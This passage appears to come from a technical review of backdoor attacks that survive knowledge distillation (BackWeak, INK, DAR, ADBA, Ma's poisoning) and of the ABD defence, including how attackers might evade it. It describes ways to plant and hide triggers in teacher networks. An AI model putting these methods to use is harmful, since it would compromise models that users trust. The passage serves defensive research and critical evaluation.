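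where $1-\delta$ is the share of images on which the prediction changes and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the pattern. Such patterns often work on several architectures, including ones for which nobody optimised them.

An attacker who optimises a trigger to push images into the target class may end up with a perturbation of this kind. The trigger would then fool the student whether or not the teacher had passed on a backdoor, so a high ASR in the student would not be evidence that the backdoor had transferred.

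Wang and Zhao tested this with a control that is easy to run. They applied the trigger to images and gave them to a clean teacher and to students distilled from that clean teacher. A genuine trigger should have almost no effect there. They call a trigger $\eta$ weak if, on a clean model,

$$\Pr_x\big[k(x+\eta) = t\big] \le p_0 + \epsilon_t$$

where $t$ is the target class, $p_0$ is the share of unaltered images that the model assigns to $t$ anyway, and $\epsilon_t$ is a small tolerance, typically ten percentage points.

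The table compares ADBA with BackWeak, Wang and Zhao's own attack. All teachers are ResNet-34s and all students are MobileNet-V2s, distilled on both the teacher's outputs and the true labels. ImageNet-50 is a 50-class version of ImageNet. The figures are ASRs in per cent, except for the last column, which gives the clean accuracy of the student distilled from the poisoned teacher.

| Attack and dataset | Clean teacher | Clean student | Poisoned teacher | Its student | Its student's accuracy |
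|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 91.6 | 80.3 |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 89.8 |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 90.1 | 62.0 | 52.0 |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 99.9 | 81.4 | 75.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger fooled the clean student slightly more often than the student of the poisoned teacher. The attack success rate of 91.6% is therefore not evidence that a backdoor passed from teacher to student.

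The objection does not hold on ImageNet-50, where ADBA's trigger had almost no effect on clean models. The backdoor still passed to the student, but a user with test images would notice the backdoored teacher's low accuracy on clean images, which was 27.3%, compared with 74.1% for the clean teacher.

Wang and Zhao also weakened the ADBA trigger on CIFAR-10 until it had no effect on the clean teacher. The student's ASR fell to 6.7%, which they take as proof that the attack depends on the trigger's ability to fool clean models. However, the poisoned teacher's own ASR had fallen to 8.1%. The attack had failed to plant a backdoor in the teacher, so this test provides little evidence about whether one would have survived distillation.

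All the ADBA figures come from Wang and Zhao's reimplementation, because the original code is not public. They chose its settings to make the two attacks comparable, and the original might behave differently. They raise the same objection to SCAR, but tested that objection only on a simplified version of SCAR that they wrote.

This objection applies less to the ordinary triggers in Hong and colleagues' study. If those triggers were universal perturbations, they would also have fooled the students distilled on clean data, but the attack success rate on those students never exceeded 11.1%.

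A universal perturbation works even on a student whose teacher was never poisoned, so choosing a trustworthy teacher or removing a backdoor from it gives no protection. A genuine backdoor comes from the teacher's weights and can in principle be removed from them. Wang and Zhao think attackers would still prefer backdoors in the physical world. A simple sticker survives changes in light and angle better than a finely tuned perturbation, and the attacker doesn't have to find a pattern that fools many architectures.

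### A faint trigger and gentle fine-tuning

BackWeak backdoors a teacher without simulating a student. The attacker trains a clean teacher, finds a faint trigger that barely affects its predictions, and then fine-tunes the teacher with small changes to the weights until the trigger makes it predict the target class.

The backdoor passes to the student because the teacher is fine-tuned gently. Wang and Zhao tried several fine-tuning speeds on CIFAR-10. At the fastest, the teacher's ASR was 100%, but its student's was only 3.6%. With gentle fine-tuning, the teacher's ASR was almost the same, 99.9%, but the student's was 97.4%. The teacher's ASR therefore doesn't indicate whether its backdoor will survive distillation. The gently fine-tuned teacher was less accurate on clean images, at 87.2% compared with 91.2%.

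Wang and Zhao suggest that fast fine-tuning creates a sharp, isolated response to the trigger without changing the outputs on clean images. Gentle fine-tuning has to build on features the network already uses, so it slightly shifts the probabilities on clean images. By copying these shifts, the student also picks up the tendency to respond to the trigger.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the effect of temperature fits it. When Wang and Zhao distilled the BackWeak teacher at a temperature of 1, the student's ASR was 21.1%. At a temperature of 3 it was 96.0%, and it stayed at about 97% up to a temperature of 9.

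An example shows how temperature could have this effect. Suppose a clean teacher gives a photograph logits of 10, 0 and 0, and gentle fine-tuning raises the target class's logit from 0 to 1. A student that still matches the clean teacher then has the following errors to correct.

| Temperature | Target's probability, clean teacher | Target's probability, poisoned teacher | Size of the gradient on the target's logit |
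|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.103 |

The student's training signal is about 1,300 times as strong at the higher temperature. This kind of backdoor would be hidden in the small probabilities that a higher temperature raises.

However, a low temperature does not always protect the student. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs, a data-free student acquired an ordinary backdoor almost completely at a temperature of 0.5.

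The true labels also offer some protection. Wang and Zhao's users train the student on both the teacher's outputs and the true labels. The student's ASR was 18.5% when the teacher's outputs had a weight of 0.1 in the loss and 99.5% when they had a weight of 0.9. Data-free distillation lacks this protection because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

BackWeak also worked when students were trained to match the teacher's internal features or the relations between samples. Across three student architectures and three distillation methods, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was between 89% and 100% in all but one case, where it was 60.8%. Even an unoptimised white patch had an ASR of 75.3% in a student trained on the teacher's outputs, though it barely affected a clean model.

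That last result changes how to read the clean-data figures in the ten-trigger comparison. A white patch closely resembles the patches that failed to pass on CIFAR-10 when Hong and colleagues distilled on real images. The same kind of patch can pass to the student or vanish depending on how the attacker trains the teacher, so the type of trigger does not determine whether the backdoor survives distillation.

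### Patterns that clean images already contain

The other approach uses a visible trigger. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of an image's grey values, roughly its contrast, as the trigger. The variance is the average squared difference between each pixel's grey value and the image's mean, so an evenly grey picture has a variance of zero.

In one version of the attack, the attacker relabels high-contrast images in the teacher's training data as the target class, without altering the images themselves. The teacher learns to associate high contrast with that class. Every collection of photographs contains some high-contrast images, so when a user later distils the teacher on trusted images, the student learns the association from them. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by raising an image's contrast.

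INK had an attack success rate above 98% after distillation on trusted data, compared with an average of 1.4% for existing attacks. It also assumes a weaker attacker than most of these studies do, one who has access to part of the teacher's training data but no control over the training.

Lee and colleagues turned the idea into a search method, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), which finds a pattern that many clean images share and changes the labels of the images that have it. The spatial version looks for a common appearance in one small region, while the frequency version uses the low frequencies, which describe how light and dark are distributed over the whole image. At test time, the attacker inserts the pattern into any other image.

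The more common the pattern is in the distillation data, the more often it exposes the student to the backdoor. If one photograph in a hundred contains the pattern, a distillation set of 100,000 clean photographs includes about 1,000 on which the teacher may favour the target class. An artificial sticker would appear in almost none of them.

Lee and colleagues compared DAR with four ordinary attacks on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18, and a ResNet-18 into one with half as many channels. The table gives ASRs in per cent. Refool, the one attack not yet described, adds reflections to the image.

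| Attack | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-18 teacher | Half-width student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.11 | 0.11 | 99.00 | 0.12 |
| Blend | 99.89 | 0.10 | 99.64 | 0.12 |
| Refool | 97.73 | 0.80 | 96.37 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | 99.98 | 0.09 | 98.25 | 0.58 |
| Spatial DAR | 99.95 | 96.23 | 99.93 | 94.83 |
| Frequency DAR | 100 | 96.65 | 100 | 98.96 |

With 1,000 balanced classes, a model without a backdoor would assign about 0.1% of images to the target class. The success rates of BadNets and Blend fell to that level in both students, so clean-data distillation seems to have removed both backdoors completely. Results on CIFAR-10 can't be as clear, because a model without a backdoor would assign about 10% of images to the target class.

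Lee and colleagues write that DAR keeps its ASR above 96% for both pairs of networks, but their table lists 94.83% for spatial DAR in the half-width student. This discrepancy is minor compared with the gap of more than 90 points between DAR and the ordinary attacks.

Students distilled from DAR's teachers were nearly as accurate as one distilled from a clean ResNet-50, which reached 70.5%. Spatial DAR gave 68.5% and frequency DAR 70.1%. The teachers lost more accuracy, 3.6 and 2.1 points respectively. Some loss is expected, because a teacher that has learned the rule will also misclassify ordinary photographs that contain the pattern. A user with labelled images might notice that too many mistakes fall into one class.

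The backdoor passed to other architectures as well. With the ResNet-50 teacher, the ASR was 84.6% to 89.9% in EfficientNetV2-B0, another convolutional network, and 88.4% to 96.2% in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

#### Why the pattern is hard to unlearn

To see which channels carry the backdoor, Lee and colleagues took the eight that contribute most to the target class on triggered images and ranked their contribution on 20,000 clean images against that of other channels. For ordinary attacks, these channels were on average between the 1st and 22nd percentile. In the DAR teachers, they were at the 52nd and 56th. The student therefore has to learn DAR's channels to classify clean images, but it can ignore the channels used by a sticker trigger.

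The frequency pattern is also more common in some classes than in others. Lee and colleagues argue that the student cannot separate such a pattern from those classes' legitimate features, and that removing it may damage those features too. This may be why lowering the weight of the teacher's outputs in the loss from 0.7 to 0.5 weakened frequency DAR less than spatial DAR. The half-width student's ASR fell from 99.0% to 94.8% for frequency DAR and from 94.8% to 52.5% for spatial DAR.

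*Pay Attention to the Triggers* applies the same principle to language models, with triggers made of tokens that are common in public datasets.

#### Is DAR a universal perturbation?

DAR also writes the same pattern into every image, so it faces the same objection as ADBA. Lee and colleagues answered it by blurring and compressing the triggered images. A universal perturbation's ASR fell from 82.9% to 12.8% under the strongest blur and to 0.2% under the strongest compression, while DAR's stayed above 99%.

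This does not settle the question, because a coarse pattern could both fool a clean model and survive blurring. Wang and Zhao's control, which measures how often a clean model assigns triggered images to the target class, would be more direct, but Lee and colleagues do not report that rate for DAR.

Other results in the paper suggest that the backdoor is in the weights. After one pruning defence, a ResNet-18 poisoned with spatial DAR had a clean accuracy of 70.1% and an ASR of 0.0%, so the trigger alone evidently does not fool a working ResNet-18. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 poisoned with frequency DAR reduced its ASR to 3.0%, although it also reduced its accuracy to 54.7%.

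### A clean teacher and poisoned images

In Ma's attack, the teacher is clean and the attacker contributes images to the distillation set. Adding a sticker and a false label to these images is not enough, because the teacher still classifies them correctly and its outputs correct the false label. On CIFAR-10, this simple attack had an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100% when the loss used only the labels, but almost zero when the loss used only the teacher's outputs.

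Ma's images avoid the correction because the teacher already mislabels them. In the CIFAR-10 test, adversarial changes made the clean teacher label photographs of deer as frogs, and each of these images also carried a white patch. The student then labelled ordinary deer photographs as frogs when they carried the patch. Ma tried eleven ways of making the adversarial changes. Six gave an ASR above 90%, even when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, but the weakest gave 6%. A student distilled without the poisoned images had an ASR of 3% to 4%.

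The attack does not need many images. When Ma replaced a tenth of the deer photographs, or 1% of the whole set, the attack success rate was still about 75%. These figures count only triggered deer images classified as frogs, whereas most studies test triggered images from every class.

On ten classes of ImageNet, Ma used a generator to make images intermediate between a chihuahua and an Egyptian cat. The attack success rate (ASR) was 90% to 98%, but in the unpoisoned control, a vision transformer student still classified 19% to 39% of chihuahuas as Egyptian cats when the patch was added. The two classes look alike, and covering part of the picture is sometimes enough to make the student confuse them.

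Ma's attack reverses the role of the true labels. When the teacher is poisoned, true labels help suppress the backdoor, and a student that relies only on the teacher is most exposed. Relying on the teacher protects the student if the teacher is clean and the data is crudely poisoned. Ma's attack would not work against a data-free user who generates all the images, but it could work against one who downloads a collection of unrelated photographs.

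### Tests with surrogate data

Almost all of these results were obtained with real images of the task. Of the purpose-built teachers, only DAR has a known test on synthetic surrogate data, and its images came from a graphics program, not from the teacher.

Lee and colleagues kept the poisoned teachers fixed and changed only the distillation images. With photographs from MS COCO, which other researchers have used as a substitute for ImageNet, both versions of DAR had an ASR of 100%. This is data-free distillation with unrelated real images, and the result shows that a pattern common in one collection of photographs can be common enough in another for the backdoor to transfer.

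With images rendered in OpenGL, a standard system for computer graphics, the ASR was 94.8% for spatial DAR and 100% for frequency DAR. But the students' clean accuracy was only about 15%, which is far above chance for 1,000 classes but too low for practical use. Any conspicuous change to an image might also easily push such a weak student into the target class. Lee and colleagues do not report results for a student distilled from a clean teacher on the same images, a comparison that would show how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor.

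Lee and colleagues also distilled on 50 ImageNet classes. When these included the target class, the ASR was 94.7% for spatial DAR and almost 100% for frequency DAR. The ASR was 0% for both without the target class, while clean accuracy stayed above 88%. They conclude that removing the target class removes the images that carry the backdoor.

That explanation is incomplete, because the paper reports that the spatial pattern is spread fairly evenly over the classes. Most of the images that contain it should therefore still be in the set, and the teacher should still favour the target class on them. Alternatively, the student in this test may have had no output for the target class, in which case it could only score 0%. The paper does not say which outputs the student had.

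BackWeak's closest test to data-free distillation used CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, so the students still learned from real images of the right objects. Their accuracy dropped, but their attack success rate was as high as on CIFAR-10 or higher. Ma used generated images as the poison, not as a substitute for missing data.

No known experiment has distilled an ADBA, SCAR, INK, BackWeak or DAR teacher with ZSKT, CMI or another method that uses the teacher to generate images. In the closest experiments, Hong, Chen and colleagues trained teachers to separate triggered images from clean ones. These teachers passed the Sig and Blend triggers to data-free students almost completely.

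BackWeak and DAR could behave differently on synthetic images. BackWeak depends on small shifts in the teacher's outputs on ordinary photographs, and nobody has measured whether the same shifts appear on abstract textures. DAR needs its pattern to appear in the generated images. Matching the batch-normalisation statistics could help, because the pattern was in the teacher's training data. An attacker who expects a data-free user may need neither method, since a plain BadNets grid had an ASR of 96.9% in a ZSKT student. The purpose-built teachers are a greater threat to users who switch to real images to escape such a backdoor.

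## Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation

Hong and colleagues found that backdoors can pass through data-free distillation and proposed a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD). ABD changes how the student trains but not the teacher itself. Its first part, the Shuffling Vaccine, reduces the influence of surrogate images that seem to activate the teacher's backdoor. The second, Self-Retrospection, runs at the end of training. It searches the student for a trigger-like pattern and trains the student not to respond to it.

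The two parts address the two suspected routes of transfer: trigger-like synthetic images and soft labels that contain traces of the backdoor. Both fit into existing distillation methods. In Hong and colleagues' released code, the vaccine adds a loss term for the synthetic images, and Self-Retrospection replaces the usual update to the student's weights.

### Channel shuffling

The vaccine adapts a method from *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) for checking whether a trained model contains a backdoor. A convolutional layer receives many channels from the previous layer and multiplies each by weights learned for that channel. Shuffling randomly reorders those weights, so the layer multiplies most channels by weights learned for a different channel.

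Cai and colleagues built on the idea that triggers activate far fewer channels than ordinary images do. In the second-to-last layer of a model poisoned with BadNets, triggered images strongly activated one channel and left the rest almost inactive, while clean images activated the channels more evenly. They observed similar differences with a clean-label attack and with WaNet, mostly in the later layers.

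Their detector measures how far shuffling moves the network's internal representation of each image, and how much this shift varies within each class. A class whose measurements differ from those of the others is probably the attacker's target. They tested the detector on seven combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, with 25 poisoned and 25 clean models for each. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was between 0.880 and 1.000. Random guessing would give 0.5.

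This detector needs no images known to be clean, but it needs the suspect model's training set, sorted by class, which a data-free user does not have. Hong and colleagues therefore used shuffling to judge single images instead of whole models.

### The Shuffling Vaccine

ABD makes a copy $\tilde{T}$ of the teacher $T$ and shuffles the channels in the copy's last five convolutional layers. Since triggered images tend to keep their original prediction in the shuffled copy, ABD scores each image $x$ by how much the output changes:

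$$\mathcal{S}(x;\tilde{T}) = \log D_{KL}\big(\tilde{T}(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means that shuffling hardly changed the output, which makes the image suspect. If the teacher outputs (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) for a triggered image and the shuffled copy outputs (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the divergence is 0.034 and the score is −3.4. If the output for a clean image changes from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), the divergence is 1.39 and the score is 0.33.

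Hong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.984 for this score, which means that a randomly chosen triggered image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time. They tested the score on images known to be clean or triggered. Nobody knows which synthetic images would pass on the backdoor, so the AUC does not measure how well the score finds harmful surrogate images.

For methods with a generator, such as ZSKT and CMI, ABD changes what the generator maximises:

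$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\phi(x)\,D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,\tilde{T}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the generator or the set of trainable images, $S$ is the student, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the defence. The switch $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the teacher and its shuffled copy choose the same class and 0 otherwise. The new term in effect penalises this agreement, so on a suspect image the generator can raise its objective by changing the pixels until the two outputs differ. Once the teacher and its copy choose different classes, the term disappears, leaving only the usual search for teacher–student disagreement.

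Single-image distillation has no generator to steer, so ABD reduces the weight of suspect patches in the student's loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\big(1-\phi(x)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\phi(x)\big)\,D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x|\theta)\big)\Big]$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a suspect patch counts a tenth as much as any other. Hong and colleagues did not delete suspect patches because a smaller training set could lead to overfitting. The switch also flags harmless images, since with ten classes, a shuffled copy whose predictions were random would still agree with the teacher on one image in ten.

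#### Does a trigger survive shuffling?

Cai and colleagues argued that shuffling is more likely to break the backdoor, which is the opposite of what the vaccine relies on. They reasoned that a trigger depends on one vital channel that no other channel can replace, while clean images have many active channels that can substitute for one another.

Some triggers did survive shuffling, but only after the model was retrained for a few epochs with shuffling at every step. A ResNet-20 retrained this way dropped from 91.4% to 16.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept an ASR of 100%. ABD does not retrain the model this way. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because a high ASR means little in a model this inaccurate.

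Both accounts can be right if the outcome depends on the particular shuffle. Suppose a trigger strongly activates one channel, and the next layer has four weights leading to the target class: 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.5. A random shuffle could pair the channel with any of these weights. Pairing it with 1 or 0.8 preserves strong evidence for the target class, while pairing it with 0 or −0.5 destroys that evidence. A clean image's evidence comes from many channels, so nearly any shuffle destroys most of it. The vaccine would then work with some shuffles and fail with others, which is what Hong and colleagues observed.

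### Choosing a shuffle

With a few triggered images, a user could try several shuffles and keep the best, but a data-free user has none, so ABD uses the distribution of scores on surrogate images instead. It first runs ordinary data-free distillation briefly and stores some of the images, 50 batches for ZSKT and 100 for single-image distillation. If a shuffle separates trigger-like images from the rest, a small group should have unusually low scores.

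The test computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores on the stored set $D_s$, then the share of images more than three standard deviations below the mean:

$$\tau = \frac{|\{x \in D_s : \mathcal{S}(x;\tilde{T}) < \mu - 3\sigma\}|}{|D_s|}$$

ABD accepts the shuffle if this share reaches 2%. Hong and colleagues compare this threshold with the 0.3% of a normal distribution that lies beyond three standard deviations, but that figure counts both tails. The lower tail alone holds about 0.13%, so the threshold requires roughly fifteen times as many low scores as a normal distribution has.

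The search stops after eight failed shuffles. In a test on models poisoned with BadNets (grid) and the Trojan watermark, 22% of shuffles passed, or about one in five. If the tries are independent, all eight fail with a probability of $0.78^8 \approx 0.14$, which would leave about one user in seven without the vaccine.

Hong and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.02 using those same two models because it combined a high AUC with a reasonable number of accepted shuffles. They do not report an acceptance rate for clean teachers. A long lower tail does not prove that there is a backdoor, since the logarithm turns any divergence close to zero into a very low score.

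The test can also miss a backdoor that affects too many images. Suppose a share $p$ of the stored images all have the same low score and the rest all have the same higher one. The low group lies more than three standard deviations below the mean only if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} > 3$$

which requires $p$ to be below 10%. If a fifth of the images were trigger-like, they would lower the mean and widen the spread so much that none of them counted as unusual. In this simple case, the test accepts a shuffle only when trigger-like images make up between 2% and 10% of the set.

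If no shuffle passes, ABD distils the student normally and relies on Self-Retrospection. If one passes, the user decides whether to add Self-Retrospection. Hong and colleagues based that decision on how much the vaccine had reduced clean accuracy, and they restarted distillation without the vaccine if the drop was large. A user with no labelled images cannot follow either rule.

### Self-Retrospection

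Self-Retrospection searches for a single pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's answers on most images, and adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ until the pattern has little effect:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(S(x_i|\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta|\theta)\big)$$

The inner maximisation searches for one change, no larger than $\epsilon$, that shifts the student's outputs as much as possible across a batch of $n$ surrogate images. The outer minimisation trains the student to give the same outputs with and without that change. Neither step requires true labels, the trigger or the target class.

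The formula comes from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, whose method, I-BAU, removes a backdoor from a model with the help of a small set of clean images. Their version is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $L$ its loss and $y_i$ the true label of $x_i$. It resembles adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small harmful changes to images. Adversarial training finds a separate change for each image, while I-BAU finds one for all of them. ABD replaces the clean images with surrogate ones and the true labels with the student's own answers on the unchanged images.

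#### The hypergradient

Zeng and colleagues tried to solve this problem by alternating between finding the worst pattern and training the model against it. In 20 runs on a model poisoned with BadNets, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the results varied widely between runs. This method treats the pattern as fixed while the weights change. That is justified if the search has found the exact maximum, but in practice the search stops before reaching it.

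I-BAU also accounts for how the pattern would respond to a change in the weights. With $F(\delta,\theta)$ for the quantity inside the minimisation and maximisation, and $\delta(\theta)$ for the pattern found at weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla\psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta F + \big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta F, \qquad \nabla\delta(\theta) = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}F\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}F$$

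The first term is what ordinary alternation uses. The second is the correction, and the sum is called the implicit hypergradient.

A case with one weight, $\theta$, and one pixel, $\delta$, shows what the correction does. Let $F = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ and $\theta = 2$. The worst pattern is $\delta = 2$, and the correct gradient for the weight is 2. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta = 1$, the first term is only 1. In the correction, $\nabla\delta$ is 1 and $\nabla_\delta F$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, so their product adds the missing 1. In a real network the correction is only approximate, because computing the inverse matrix exactly would take too long.

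One round of Self-Retrospection has four steps:

1. Run a batch of surrogate images through teacher and student and compute the usual distillation loss.
2. Start $\delta$ as random noise and change it ten times, each time increasing the divergence between the student's outputs with and without it.
3. Estimate the correction with five rounds of an approximate solver.
4. Update the student's weights with the sum of the distillation gradient and the hypergradient.

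Distillation has to continue during these rounds because a student that gave every image the same output would satisfy the new objective perfectly. The distillation loss prevents that. Hong and colleagues ran Self-Retrospection for the last 800 batches of ZSKT and for the last three epochs of CMI and single-image distillation.

The original method, I-BAU, works well with real images. When Zeng and colleagues gave it 5,000 clean labelled images from CIFAR-10, it reduced the Trojan watermark's ASR from almost 100% to 3.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. With 100 images, the ASR was 4.0%, but accuracy dropped by eight points. Self-Retrospection alone left the same trigger with an ASR of 44.1% in a ZSKT student. The networks and poisoning rates were different, but the lack of real images probably explains part of the gap, because the pattern that changes the student's answers on ZSKT's abstract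 textures may not be the one that changes them on photographs.

### How well ABD works

The table gives some of Hong and colleagues' results, in per cent. The students are WRN-16-1 networks. The teachers are WRN-16-2 networks, except those marked "deeper teacher", which are WRN-40-2.

| Distillation | Trigger | Clean accuracy without → with ABD | ASR without → with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | BadNets (grid) | 71.9 → 68.3 | 96.9 → 0.7 |
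| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | BadNets (square) | 80.8 → 77.9 | 37.8 → 1.9 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | Trojan watermark | 82.7 → 78.2 | 93.9 → 22.5 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | Blend | 77.0 → 71.5 | 74.4 → 23.1 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | Trojan 3×3 | 80.9 → 71.7 | 96.8 → 33.3 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10 | $l_2$-invisible | 82.0 → 70.7 | 0.3 → 1.9 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10, deeper teacher | Trojan watermark | 87.6 → 82.9 | 54.5 → 5.8 |
| ZSKT, CIFAR-10, deeper teacher | BadNets (grid) | 84.2 → 76.9 | 4.6 → 10.7 |
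| ZSKT, GTSRB | BadNets (grid) | 87.0 → 78.4 | 99.5 → 13.0 |
| CMI, CIFAR-10 | Trojan watermark | 89.1 → 79.8 | 99.0 → 8.0 |
| CMI, CIFAR-10 | BadNets (square) | 88.3 → 83.2 | 95.9 → 6.0 |
| Single image, CIFAR-10 | Trojan watermark | 82.3 → 62.3 | 100 → 21.8 |
| Single image, CIFAR-10 | BadNets (grid) | 79.8 → 78.2 | 99.6 → 14.5 |

ABD greatly weakened every backdoor that had transferred well. Against BadNets (grid) under ZSKT, it reduced the ASR below the 4.3% left by distilling on clean images. Other backdoors remained usable. The 3 × 3 patch still worked on a third of the images. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try three images would succeed with at least one about 70% of the time.

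ABD lowered the student's accuracy by about six points on average across the ten triggers tested with ZSKT. Users cannot tell whether the backdoor has transferred, so they accept this loss even when there is nothing to remove. The $l_2$-invisible trigger had no effect on the undefended student, yet ABD lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, the largest loss of the ten. The BadNets grid also mostly failed to transfer from the deeper teacher, and in that case the defended student had lower accuracy and a higher ASR than the undefended one.

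With the deeper teacher, ABD also had its best result compared with distillation on clean data. Against the Trojan watermark, the defended student's ASR was 5.8%, close to the 5.3% of a student distilled on 10,000 clean images, and the defended student's accuracy was nearly 12 points higher. A user with only a small clean set might therefore lose more accuracy by distilling on it than by using ABD.

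Accuracy fell most, by 20 points, with single-image distillation and the Trojan watermark, and the ASR was still 21.8%. With BadNets (grid), the same method lost less than two points of accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that the patches are more likely to contain something like the watermark than a small grid. If so, the vaccine would flag far more patches as suspect when the trigger is the watermark, and the student would learn little from them. Hong and colleagues do not report how many patches the vaccine flagged.

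In their own results, CMI lost 9.3 points of accuracy with the watermark, about twice as much as ZSKT, which contradicts their claim that CMI lost the least of the three methods. CMI's defended students were the most accurate in the comparison because they started from a higher level.

ABD lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on traffic signs. Zeng and colleagues had found models easier to defend on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, and their models gained accuracy on the signs, but they had 5,000 clean images to train on. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to the simplicity of the signs, which is also how they explain the high transfer rate.

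### What each part contributes

Hong and colleagues also tested the two parts separately under ZSKT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | BadNets (grid) | Trojan watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 / 87.8 | 82.7 / 93.9 |
| Shuffling Vaccine only | 67.2 / 0.3 | 79.0 / 57.0 |
| Self-Retrospection only | 68.3 / 76.2 | 79.7 / 44.1 |
| Both | 68.3 / 0.7 | 78.2 / 22.5 |

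The vaccine stopped the BadNets grid almost from the start of training, but the watermark still worked on more than half of the images. Self-Retrospection barely affected the grid. It weakened the watermark more than the vaccine did, but not enough to make the student safe. The two defenses together worked better against the watermark than either did alone.

For this experiment, Hong and colleagues switched off the test that selects a shuffle, to show how the vaccine can fail. However, the figures for both parts together are identical to those in their main comparison. The paper does not directly compare results with and without the selection test, so it is unclear how much the test improves them.

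The paper attributes Self-Retrospection's failure on the grid trigger to its search, which finds the pattern with the strongest effect on the student. That pattern may be a universal perturbation rather than the trigger, in which case the method trains away the perturbation and leaves the backdoor in place. This matters most to users for whom no shuffle passes the test, because Self-Retrospection is their only remaining defense.

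ABD adds little to the running time. In a test with one trigger on small networks, Hong and colleagues found that the running time of ZSKT with ABD was "only 1.03 times higher" than without it, which apparently means about 3% more time. The vaccine requires additional passes through three shuffled copies of the teacher, which ABD combines because the effect of one shuffle depends on chance. Self-Retrospection needs a lot of computation per batch, with ten search steps and five solver rounds, but it runs only at the end.

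### Attackers who know the defence

Hong and colleagues tested ABD only against attacks that predate it. An attacker who controls the teacher's training and expects ABD to be used could try to violate its assumptions.

The vaccine assumes that the backdoor depends on few channels. An attacker could train the teacher to spread it over many, so that shuffling disrupts triggered images as much as clean ones. In DAR's teachers, the channels that serve the backdoor also help to classify clean images, which suggests that a backdoor need not be as isolated as one triggered by an ordinary sticker. Shuffling was originally used to detect poisoned models, and it has failed to do so against another attack. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) reports that shuffling had an average AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing.

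An attacker could also plant several backdoors. Cai and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.978 with two target classes, but only 0.770 when five of the ten classes were targets. Self-Retrospection searches for one pattern at a time, though repeated rounds may find others. Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a CIFAR-10 model with seven triggers and seven target classes. Using clean images, it lowered the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0% and reduced accuracy by 8.5 points. Hong and colleagues leave multiple triggers to future work.

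The selection test is another weak point. An attacker need only make the surrogate images' scores look ordinary, without defeating every shuffle. ABD then falls back on Self-Retrospection, which left the BadNets grid trigger with an ASR of 76.2%. An attacker can also weaken Self-Retrospection by making a harmless pattern affect the model more strongly than the trigger does. No known study has tried any of these attacks on ABD, so their difficulty is unknown.

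### A test by another group

Hong, Chen and colleagues seem to have run the only independent test. They ran the published ABD code on their own teachers, the ones trained to separate triggered images from clean ones. They used CMI to distil a ResNet-34 teacher into a ResNet-18 student. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Defence | Blend | Sig |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 / 99.9 | 46.0 / 100 |
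| Shuffling Vaccine only | 37.5 / 99.8 | 34.8 / 100 |
| Both parts | 16.4 / 98.1 | 37.8 / 100 |

ABD made the students less accurate and left the backdoors in place. The Sig result is clearer because that student still classified 37.8% of clean images correctly. With Blend, the defended student was close to guessing, so its ASR of 98.1% is weak evidence about the backdoor.

The selection test is one possible cause. CMI's images for these teachers visibly contained features of the trigger, and if such images made up much more than a tenth of the stored set, the test could not have identified a good shuffle. Hong, Chen and colleagues do not say whether any shuffle passed. ABD's settings may also have been wrong for the task, since its developers had chosen them for small WideResNets, and Hong, Chen and colleagues were comparing ABD with their own method.

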